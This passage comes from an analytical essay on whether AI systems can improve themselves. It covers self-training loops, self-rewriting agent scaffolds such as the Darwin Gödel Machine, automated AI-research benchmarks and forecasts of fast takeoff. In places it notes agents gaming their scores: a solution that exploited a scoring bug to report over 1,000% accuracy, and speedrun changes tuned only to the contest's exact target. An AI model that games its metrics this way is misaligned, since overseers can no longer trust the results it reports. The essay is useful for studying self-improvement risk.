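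This is a real minimum capability level, but the theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each step has the same fixed number of options, and the model is equally accurate for all of them. Training reproduces the kept examples exactly. The model receives only the result of the previous step, while real language models also receive the original question and their earlier work. Chang and colleagues show that a model given the question can learn to get from a particular mistake to the right answer, in which case the mistake never leaves the training data.

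The theorem also assumes a practically unlimited number of attempts. One of the paper's test problems has three steps with 64 options each. A model that is right 11% of the time at each step does far better than the 1.6% expected by chance. Yet by the paper's formula, it gets the final answer right only 1.66% of the time, compared with 1.56% for guessing, and about nine in ten of those correct answers contain mistakes in the reasoning. Learning from such a small difference takes many samples.

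Chang and colleagues tested the theorem on three open-weight models: GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). The models improved roughly as predicted, and often faster. When GPT-2 started with chance-level accuracy on two steps, it improved somewhat but did not reach near-perfect accuracy. However, the researchers had wiped the models' weights and retrained them on deliberately noisy examples to set each step's starting accuracy. The tests therefore support the theorem but don't show whether ordinary pre-trained models meet its condition.

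For ordinary models, "better than random guessing" is also hard to interpret. A language model can write any text, and the chance of producing a correct proof by typing at random is practically zero, so almost any trained model does better. In practice, it matters whether the model finds a right answer within a feasible number of attempts.

### Why the gains run out

STaR-like loops do start with real pre-trained models, but they have tended to stop improving after three to five rounds. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They ran nine rounds on competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem, and checked each final answer against the known one.

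The model's first-attempt accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while its correct solutions became much more alike. The share of problems it could solve in at least one of many attempts rose at first, then fell almost to the level reached by training on human solutions. The loop therefore seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones, and there is little left to select from once its attempts all look the same.

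Zeng and colleagues kept the solutions varied by improving the verifier with a second model that scored each step of the reasoning. They also developed a method that adjusts the randomness of the attempts and the strictness of the filter during training. It outperformed versions with fixed settings in mathematics and, with the open-weight Llama 3 8B, in programming. The usual plateau is therefore partly due to poor settings. These models are also small and old by current standards, so the figure of three to five rounds may not apply to newer ones.

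Even a well-tuned loop of this type depends on people for its questions and answers. Self-play is meant to remove this dependence by having the model create its own problems. It works well in chess because the rules determine who won, without error and with almost no computation. Running the code can provide a similar check for some programming problems. For most other questions, the model would have to judge its own answers, which can make it more consistent without making it more accurate. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, flawed self-assessment can reinforce mistaken beliefs.

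Another way to reduce the dependence is to get more out of the same human text. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reports that a model can use a fixed amount of human data to generate synthetic text that improves its own pre-training. Yang did not allow distillation from any off-the-shelf model already trained to follow instructions, so the gain has to come from using the original data more fully rather than from catching up with such a model. The result suggests that a retraining loop can start without a teacher model, but a fixed collection of text can't supply new knowledge indefinitely.

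### The minimum for this loop

A retraining loop can start with a very weak model if the task is narrow and the verifier is good. SmolLM2-135M was above the improvement threshold for news summaries when its output was judged against human references. The minimum capability depends on the task and on the available compute. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 1,000 attempts to get one useful example.

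The verifier must also be much better when right answers are rare. If only one answer in 1,000 is right, a verifier that accepts every right answer and just 1% of the wrong ones produces a set in which only 9% of the answers are right. This is a serious obstacle to going beyond what the model can already do, because right answers are rarest on the hardest problems. Mathematics and programming are the most promising areas for such loops because proof checkers and good tests accept very few wrong answers.

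Early progress in a loop that passes this minimum can look like acceleration. In the two-step example, the share of right final answers rises by 5 points in the first round, then 15, then 20. The next round adds only 7, which brings the share to 99.7% and leaves almost nothing to learn from those questions. With a fixed but imperfect verifier, the limit on accuracy can be well below 100%, and the loop becomes subcritical as the model approaches it.

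For progress to keep accelerating, each improved model would have to make the next round of training more productive. It could do this by writing harder questions, building verifiers that catch mistakes the old ones missed, or finding better training methods. Getting better at a fixed set of mathematics problems does not necessarily make a model better at any of these. The experiments with STaR and filtered data keep the training method fixed and use questions and checks that people supplied, so they measure whether a model can learn from its own successes but not whether it can improve the training process.

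## Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike those retraining experiments, a scaffold loop can change the improvement process itself, because the code it rewrites can include the code that does the rewriting. It could therefore get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Several experiments since 2023 have raised benchmark scores this way, but it is much less clear that the later versions were better at improving themselves.

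### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an improver, a program that rewrites itself. The improver takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, and tries to return a version with a higher score. The first improver, called the seed improver, prompts a language model for several new versions of the code, scores them and returns the best.

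To work on its own code, it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average result that an improver achieves on ordinary tasks, which they call its meta-utility:

û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

The improver I takes a function u that scores solutions, a starting solution s to a task, and a language model L, and returns a solution I(u, s, L). In each round, the current improver searches for a new improver with a higher meta-utility, and the new one runs the next round.

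The main test problem was learning parity with noise. The solver receives ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether the bits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some labels are wrong. The solver must predict the correct labels of new strings, and guessing gets half of them right. Routine algebra would solve the problem if every label were correct, but researchers believe the errors make it intractable for long strings. Ten-bit strings are still manageable.

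While rewriting the improver, the model had only placeholders for the task and solution, so it couldn't tailor the improver to parity problems.

### A threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The average score on 50 new parity problems rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. Because all three models went through the same procedure, this is still the most direct evidence that a scaffold loop needs a minimum level of capability.

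GPT-3.5 occasionally succeeded, with three of its 25 runs (12%) gaining at least 3%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but it implemented them too simply or incorrectly. For example, one kind of improver replaced random strings in a few lines of whatever code it received. This did less damage to short parity solutions than to the improver's own longer code. Sometimes the loop selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended further progress. Mixtral declined more slowly, partly because its changes were small and mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

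GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% to 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4 writing elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network. A model's initial score on the task therefore poorly predicted whether it could improve the improver.

The sample is small, with three models, one task and only five runs with GPT-4. One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the seed on five other tasks, raising the score on a standard logic problem from 21% to 75% but on a scheduling-like assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%. These results suggest that the improvement was real, but they place the threshold only somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues also suggest that a stronger scaffold or a larger budget might make up for a weaker model, which would lower the threshold.

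### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil every later round. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dealt with this by keeping an archive of agents. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin version relies on tests:

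1. The system picks an agent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. That agent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its weights frozen, made all the changes to the agents' code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them and never produced it.

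On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop used to choose its agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark (16.5 points versus 24), as one would expect after picking the top scorer from dozens of noisy results.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with two controls, and it beat both. The first control kept the archive but had the original agent make every modification. It improved at first, but its gains quickly tapered off. The second let agents modify themselves but always built on the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder.

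An archive can also lower the capability a loop needs. Suppose only 12% of a model's changes help and the rest do harm. A loop that always builds on its latest version will probably get worse. If it instead tries ten changes to the same agent, there is a 72% chance that at least one will help. The loop can then build on that one, provided its tests can identify it.

The scaffold's value still depended on the model running it. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other models into the best SWE-bench agent, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini.

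The loop started from a deliberately basic agent, and most of the changes it produced were already known to be good engineering practice. The agents learned to view files a few lines at a time, replace specific strings instead of whole files, and make several attempts and pick the best. The resulting agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best closed ones.

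### The Huxley and Mendel machines

The Darwin machine uses each agent's own score to choose which agent to modify next. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, uses the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 80, while agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 50 of 80. Other things being equal, the Darwin machine would be more likely to pick A, and the Huxley machine would be more likely to pick B.

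In both systems, an agent edits itself after studying one attempt at one task, usually a failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's to see what the other did differently. In one case, an agent had learned to treat a task's tests as strict specifications for names, values and error messages. An agent from a separate branch had failed the same task, but it picked up the habit by comparing its attempt with the first agent's and then solved the task.

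The base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Each run included 24 modifications and 200 task evaluations. The Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight high-end chips. The table shows scores on subsets of 60 tasks. For the last two rows, Liu and colleagues took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them without further changes.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley machine | Mendel machine |
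|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Liu and colleagues summarise the Polyglot result as a rise from 50.8% to 93.3%, but this combines two test sets. The starting score comes from the subset, while 93.3% is the final agent's score on the full benchmark, where it solved 210 of 225 tasks. The like-for-like rise is to 93.2%. (The subset percentages fit 59 tasks better than 60, so one task may have dropped out.)

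The final agent did about as well on the full benchmark as on the subset, even though most of the full benchmark played no part in its evolution, so it probably didn't just memorise fixes for particular tasks. But it improved by about 42 points on Polyglot, compared with 10 to 13 on the other benchmarks, so much of what it learned was probably specific to exercises like Polyglot's.

The evidence that the Mendel machine is better than the Huxley machine is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, the five-point difference amounts to three tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between agents, the Mendel machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, though it still had the other new comparison. They acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, and differences this small could be chance.

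In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues doubted that their loop would work consistently with any open-weight model of the time. This result shows that an open-weight model can now run a more sophisticated loop and make large gains.

### Whether a better base model improves more

If a scaffold loop has a capability threshold, models further above it might improve more. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the SWE-bench Verified experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model specialised for programming.

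| | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 80 billion | 35 billion |
| Tasks solved at the start | 20 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Tasks solved at the end | 25 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Gain in percentage points | 8 | 10 |
| Gain relative to starting score | 25% | 15% |
| Net reduction in failures | 13% | 32% |

(One passage in the paper gives the smaller model's final score as 61.7%, but its tables give 78.3%, which is 47 tasks.)

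The smaller model improved by one more task than the larger one and eliminated a much larger share of its failures, but the larger model improved more relative to its starting score.

Liu and colleagues argue that the smaller model's advantage was its general reasoning. It scored 86% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the larger model scored 74%. It also led by about 20 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. Before changing an agent's code, a model has to work out why the agent failed, and a model trained mainly to write code might do that badly.

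This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-3.5's failures in the earlier experiment, but a difference of one task can't establish it. The experiment also used each model both to edit the agent and to solve the tasks, so a low score could reflect weak editing or weak task-solving. A cleaner test would have several models edit copies of the same agent, then run every edited agent on a single model. On Polyglot, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet edit the agents and o3-mini solve the tasks, but Claude was the only editor.

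The experiment still suggests that the relevant skill is diagnosing an agent's failures, which ordinary coding benchmarks measure only indirectly. This is a reason not to state the threshold as a parameter count or a coding score.

### Whether the improver got better

These loops can accelerate only if later agents are better than earlier ones at making improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume they are, because modifying an agent is a coding task and the benchmarks measure coding.

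There are good reasons to doubt that skill at ordinary tasks and skill at self-improvement rise together. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on the parity task with the seed improver but was much worse at rewriting the improver. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks need not be better at optimising itself. The Huxley machine's method would also be of little use if an agent's own score reliably predicted how well its descendants would do.

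The question is even harder to answer when benchmark scores are close to 100%. Suppose an agent starts at 50%, and successive modifications remove 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the remaining failures. The agent is getting better at improving itself, but its score goes from 50% to 65%, 79%, 89.5% and 95.8%, so the gains shrink from 15 points to about 6. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Mendel machine's agent has only 15 tasks left to solve, so further modifications couldn't add more than seven points.

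The control in which the original agent made every modification is better evidence. Gains in that control tapered off sooner, so the self-modified agents were probably better at making further changes, at least for a while. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same fresh agent to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results. If the last agent produced much larger gains, that would show it had become better at improving agents.

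These loops still depend on things they can't change. The model's weights are frozen, and in the Darwin machine the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed too. People also supply the tasks and the tests that score the answers, and mistakes in those tests can reward bad solutions. In an early version of the parity experiment, a solution could receive an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning its predictions in an unexpected format. A loop that maximises such a score will keep that solution and build on it.

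### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think current systems lack a more basic ability, which they call introspection. A program with this ability can simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and use it to change itself. They conjecture that an AI system needs a usable description of itself to keep improving without people, just as von Neumann's automaton needs a description of itself to reproduce.

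Their mathematics begins with programs that print their own source code. Such a program contains a template of its code, along with instructions for filling in the template with the template itself. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 generalises the trick, so that a program can obtain its own code and carry out any computation on it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version, which can then do the same. They prove three main results:

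- Starting from such a program, some finite series of self-modifications leads to any other program.
- Suppose a finite program gets no copy of its code from outside and can make any specified edit to any part of itself. Then it must contain a description of itself and machinery to expand that description into the full code.
- No general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement.

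These results are much weaker than the conjecture. The proof of the first one tries every possible string in turn and accepts every change, good or bad. Reaching a particular 1,000-bit program this way could take around 2^1000 steps. The result therefore shows that every program can eventually be reached, but not that a program can find improvements.

The second result applies only to systems that can edit every part of themselves. The Darwin machine improved even though it can't do this. The proof is that a program that can make any edit can also make an empty one, and it must reproduce all its own code to output the unchanged result.

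The third result shows that no procedure can judge every program correctly, but developers only need to test particular changes well enough. The construction avoids the problem by limiting how long each simulation runs.

The theorems do not show that a system with introspection will improve or that one without it will get worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that performance also depends on how the system evaluates and modifies itself, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. A program with a useless method of choosing edits could satisfy the formal definition, so the threshold is not a level of capability. The idea that improvement fades below the threshold and continues above it rests on an analogy with von Neumann's work.

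The evidence on whether language models can introspect is mixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. But Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign that they had such privileged access to themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only fragmentary self-knowledge, which they call "quasi-introspection".

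### Tools in place of introspection

A model may not need much introspection if its tools provide the same information. An agent in the Darwin machine can open its own source files, run modified copies of itself and read logs of what went wrong. The Mendel machine adds comparisons with other agents. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what a change will do, because it can test it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this reply's point that a system needs no internal description if its environment supplies its code, but they argue that such a system is not autonomous because it remains "tethered to external scaffolding". They also warn that records of a system's abilities and failures are approximate, so a system that relies on them may miss some problems. Their threshold is therefore closer to the autonomy threshold than to the improvement threshold.

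The scaffolding counts as external if the boundary is drawn around the model, but the source files, logs and test programs can all be inside the system that runs the loop. An open-weight model's weights can be inside the system too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang object that the weights are far too large for a model to read in its context window (the text it can process at once), but a training program can change them without the model reading them. The tasks and the standard for a good answer are harder to bring inside, because in these experiments they came from people.

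A complete description is not enough either. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had the improver's entire code in their prompts, but GPT-3.5 tended to damage the code, while GPT-4 could usually make good use of it. The models differed in their skill at diagnosing and editing code, which is a more promising place to look for a minimum capability than introspection in the formal sense.

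## How well current models do the research that produces better models

A loop that improves only the scaffold leaves the base model unchanged. To produce a better model, an AI system has to improve how models are trained, and the improvement has to carry over to the next model. Most public evidence on whether agents can do this comes from very small models, because testing an idea on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. On these small models, agents now find real improvements, but they tend to find a few easy ones quickly and then stop making progress.

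### Agents and people on the same budget

An agent can look better than a person simply because it spent more on chips. To allow for this, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people on smaller budgets and worse value on larger ones.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two in April 2026, in 82 steps.

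The cost of people's work was the hard part to estimate. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent around 140 hours on changes that added up to a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code. It estimated about 10 hours for each 1%, but its estimates for the six records were too low, and correcting for this gave about 16. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs roughly $2,500.

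METR then ran agents based on six models. Each agent started from the 78th record and had 32 high-end chips, up to five days, and up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimates that people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

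The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, which the model found by timing the steps in its training logs. He would have rejected changes that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached that target. Most of the rest was what he called "fiddling with knobs" and was less useful for other models.

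The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the top row. The change from no success with the older models to some success with the newer ones is much better evidence than any single horizon.

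METR's setup may underestimate the agents. The agents spent 70% to 90% of their budget on experiments, probably wastefully, while the estimate for humans leaves out chips and most background thinking. Earlier agents had also contributed to the 78th record, so some of the easiest improvements were already gone. On the other hand, developers may have trained these models on the speedrun itself. In an earlier note, METR (2026) also warned that training such a small model probably differs a lot from frontier training and is only one part of AI research.

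Surprisingly, the labour needed for each further 1% cut in the speedrun's training time stayed about the same as that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means that ideas were not getting harder to find. In the growth models, β would then be close to zero, the return to research would be enormous, and even weak feedback from AI would make progress accelerate. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The records also leave out people who tried and failed and research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere.

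### The apple-picking model

An agent that can beat a person with a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily produce ten times the gain if it is run ten times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach above a certain height. Once it has picked the apples within reach, running it again achieves almost nothing.

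In their model, the share of apples left on the tree is

h·e^(−px − ay) + (1 − h)·e^(−px)

where h is the share within the robot's reach, x is spending on people, y is spending on robots, and p and a are the rates at which people and robots find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person for the same money. With made-up rates, the shares picked are:

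| Spending | Robot alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400. An orchard owner who can hire both should switch from the robot to people earlier, after spending about $1,350, because from then on a person finds more than the robot for each additional dollar.

In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents makes the discoveries within its reach and then stalls, so autonomous research produces a series of one-time jumps rather than the permanent increase in the rate of progress that the growth models predict. Overall progress could still look smooth, since companies release models often and each human discovery may create new work for agents.

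Several other observations fit Cunningham and Shetty's model. Cunningham (2026) finds in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. In a separate note, METR (2026) says there is some reason to believe that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. In the speedrun, Muon, a training method that people developed for it, cut training time by 21%, while two AI-generated changes that Cunningham and Shetty examined cut it by about 1% each. But Cunningham and Shetty also worked on the expenditure horizon, so its agreement with their model isn't independent confirmation.

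Their calibration is also imprecise. They say in one place that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month.

To turn the model into a self-improvement loop, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot eat the apples and grow. If growing one centimetre lets it reach enough new apples to grow another 0.8, the growth fades, as in the toy multiplier. If the new apples are enough for another 1.1 centimetres, growth is self-sustaining until the robot comes to a sparser part of the tree.

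Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model includes a minimum capability, because people have to pick a certain number of apples before they can build a robot that reaches any. After that, whether the robot's growth sustains itself depends on how densely the apples hang at its current height, so a taller robot is not necessarily closer to the threshold for self-sustaining growth. An AI model could be above that threshold for improving scaffolds, where ideas are easy to test, and below it for pre-training, where it can take a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. Nobody has measured the density of apples for scaffolds or pre-training, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of their work a proof of concept.

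### Changing how a model learns

The speedrun rewards any change that saves time, including better use of the chips. Better chip use can save only so much time, because software can't make chips run faster than their maximum speed. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loop will compound mainly through better training algorithms, since every later training run benefits from them.

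The benchmark has ten tasks. In each, an agent receives the code of a real research project and has four hours on one chip to improve the project's training algorithm. The agent can test its ideas with a quick, approximate measure. The experimenters then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a test that the agent could not run.

A score of 0 means that the final model is no better than an uninformed guess, 0.1 means that it matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. The average scores were:

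| Model | Average score | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | Closed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | Closed |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | Open |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | Closed |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | Closed |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | Closed |

On average, every model, including the open-weight one, beat the algorithms that researchers had written. But in 124 of the 290 attempts (43%), the agent made the project worse.

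Kimi K3's third place probably overstates how well it compares with the other models. Chi and colleagues tested it only at its highest reasoning effort, while the other models' scores are averages over five or six effort levels. More effort raised the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

Opus 5 may also have found more than a sixth of the possible improvement, because no algorithm could reach a "perfect" score on several of the tasks. One task requires a perplexity of 1, which would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a good researcher would have done better in four hours.

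Of the 263 submissions in which agents changed anything, 141 only adjusted things like training budgets and settings, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed what the model learns from or how it learns, and averaged 0.226. Higher effort raised the share of the second kind of submission from 8% to 64%. These results suggest that agents often fail to attempt the most valuable kind of work, even when they are capable of some of it. They don't prove that changing the algorithm caused the better scores, since an agent that thinks for longer may also do everything else better.

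Other benchmarks are easier to do well on without inventing anything. In PostTrainBench, an agent must post-train a small base model within a time limit. Chi and colleagues point out that the biggest gains there come from choosing good data and a good starting point rather than from changing the learning method.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program lets an agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small model. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found around 20 improvements that Karpathy had not found by hand. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. But Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings, and two conventional search algorithms did better. If so, much simpler programs can do some of what looks like AI research.

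### Research without a score to improve

All of these tests specify what the agent should optimise. Researchers usually also have to decide which ideas are worth testing and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it learned from.

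The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for chips. They did all of the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

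The papers were bad, however. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, one scored 2 and the other 1.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, so lack of ideas was not the main problem. The agents tested these hypotheses on small, often hand-picked datasets, took the weak results as final and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

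The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

The rejections suggest that a model might be usable as a verifier. If a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could train on its judgements, much as a retraining loop keeps only the answers that pass a test. The AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

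Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still thin. It covers two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and newer ones may do better. It is also unclear how much progress at AI companies depends on this sort of research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, the failures matter much less.

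### What the companies report

AI companies can observe the research loop directly, but they publish only parts of what they see.

Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This seems to conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, but it may be easier to choose well at a single point than to notice, three days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong. However, only 4 of the 18 Anthropic staff surveyed thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

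Measures of output are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which is twice the productivity gain they reported. Discoveries also may not increase in proportion to the amount of code a company writes.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this.

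According to Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI aims to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", and later a fully automated workforce. But the number of agents a company runs doesn't show how much they can do alone, and a task that an agent finishes only with a person's help is weak evidence of autonomy.

None of these figures measures how much more research a company gets done with one extra ECI point. The increase would have to be about 15% for progress to accelerate by itself.

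Reaching the thresholds in companies' safety policies would not guarantee that AI progress accelerates either. METR says many of those policies would count AI research as automated if agents became better value than people at any budget, across all of frontier AI research. Ajeya Cotra's "parity" would also apply at that point. But both definitions only compare the capability of AI systems with that of human researchers.

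In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) gave 8%. Different people made these forecasts in different settings, so the gap may not mean much. Someone could also consistently hold both views by expecting full automation but doubting that it would speed up progress that much.

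### "Lossy self-improvement"

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help build better models. He doubts this will lead to a fast takeoff, which would require the loop to run without people, bring larger gains each time and lose no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

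His main objection is that the work agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve one score, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. He criticises PostTrainBench for this reason. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model also has to stay good at everything else.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from more agents. Copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and someone has to direct them. A researcher might make good use of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He cites a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be shared out limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast.

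Finally, people will keep deciding who gets the chips. With billions of dollars at stake, Lambert doesn't expect companies to give an AI system large amounts of computing power to run experiments from start to finish.

The evidence supports the first objection fairly well, since agents did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues but could not turn it into good research. The second objection also has some support, since GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the speedrun code, most of them small variations on the same few settings. The argument about chips is weaker. It may rule out a loop that runs without people, but acceleration doesn't require such a loop.

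Hyperdimensional makes the best opposing case, though it doesn't address Lambert directly. It argues that most AI research is tedious work that yields small gains in efficiency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put their combined effect at roughly a fourfold gain a year. If these small gains drive progress, agents can contribute without great ideas. Researchers who do have great ideas could use thousands of agents to test variations on them.

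In the essay's example, a company has 800 people looking for small gains and 200 exploring new approaches. If every advance needed both kinds of work, then by Amdahl's law, fully automating the 800 jobs could make progress at most five times as fast. But the two groups can often work separately, and then the limit doesn't apply because the small gains don't have to wait for new approaches.

The small gains could still run out. According to Hyperdimensional, ten times as many researchers probably wouldn't bring ten times the yearly gain, and automation might double it or raise it by only a fifth. Either increase would be valuable, but neither would be self-sustaining unless the next model increased the gain further.

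So the disagreement is largely about how many small improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which is the density of apples in Cunningham and Shetty's model. It would help to repeat METR's experiment with each new model, starting each agent from the code the previous one left behind. If the speedups keep getting larger, better models are reaching new improvements faster than they use them up. If the speedups shrink, Lambert is probably right, at least about this kind of research.

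## Whether open-weight models could cross the threshold

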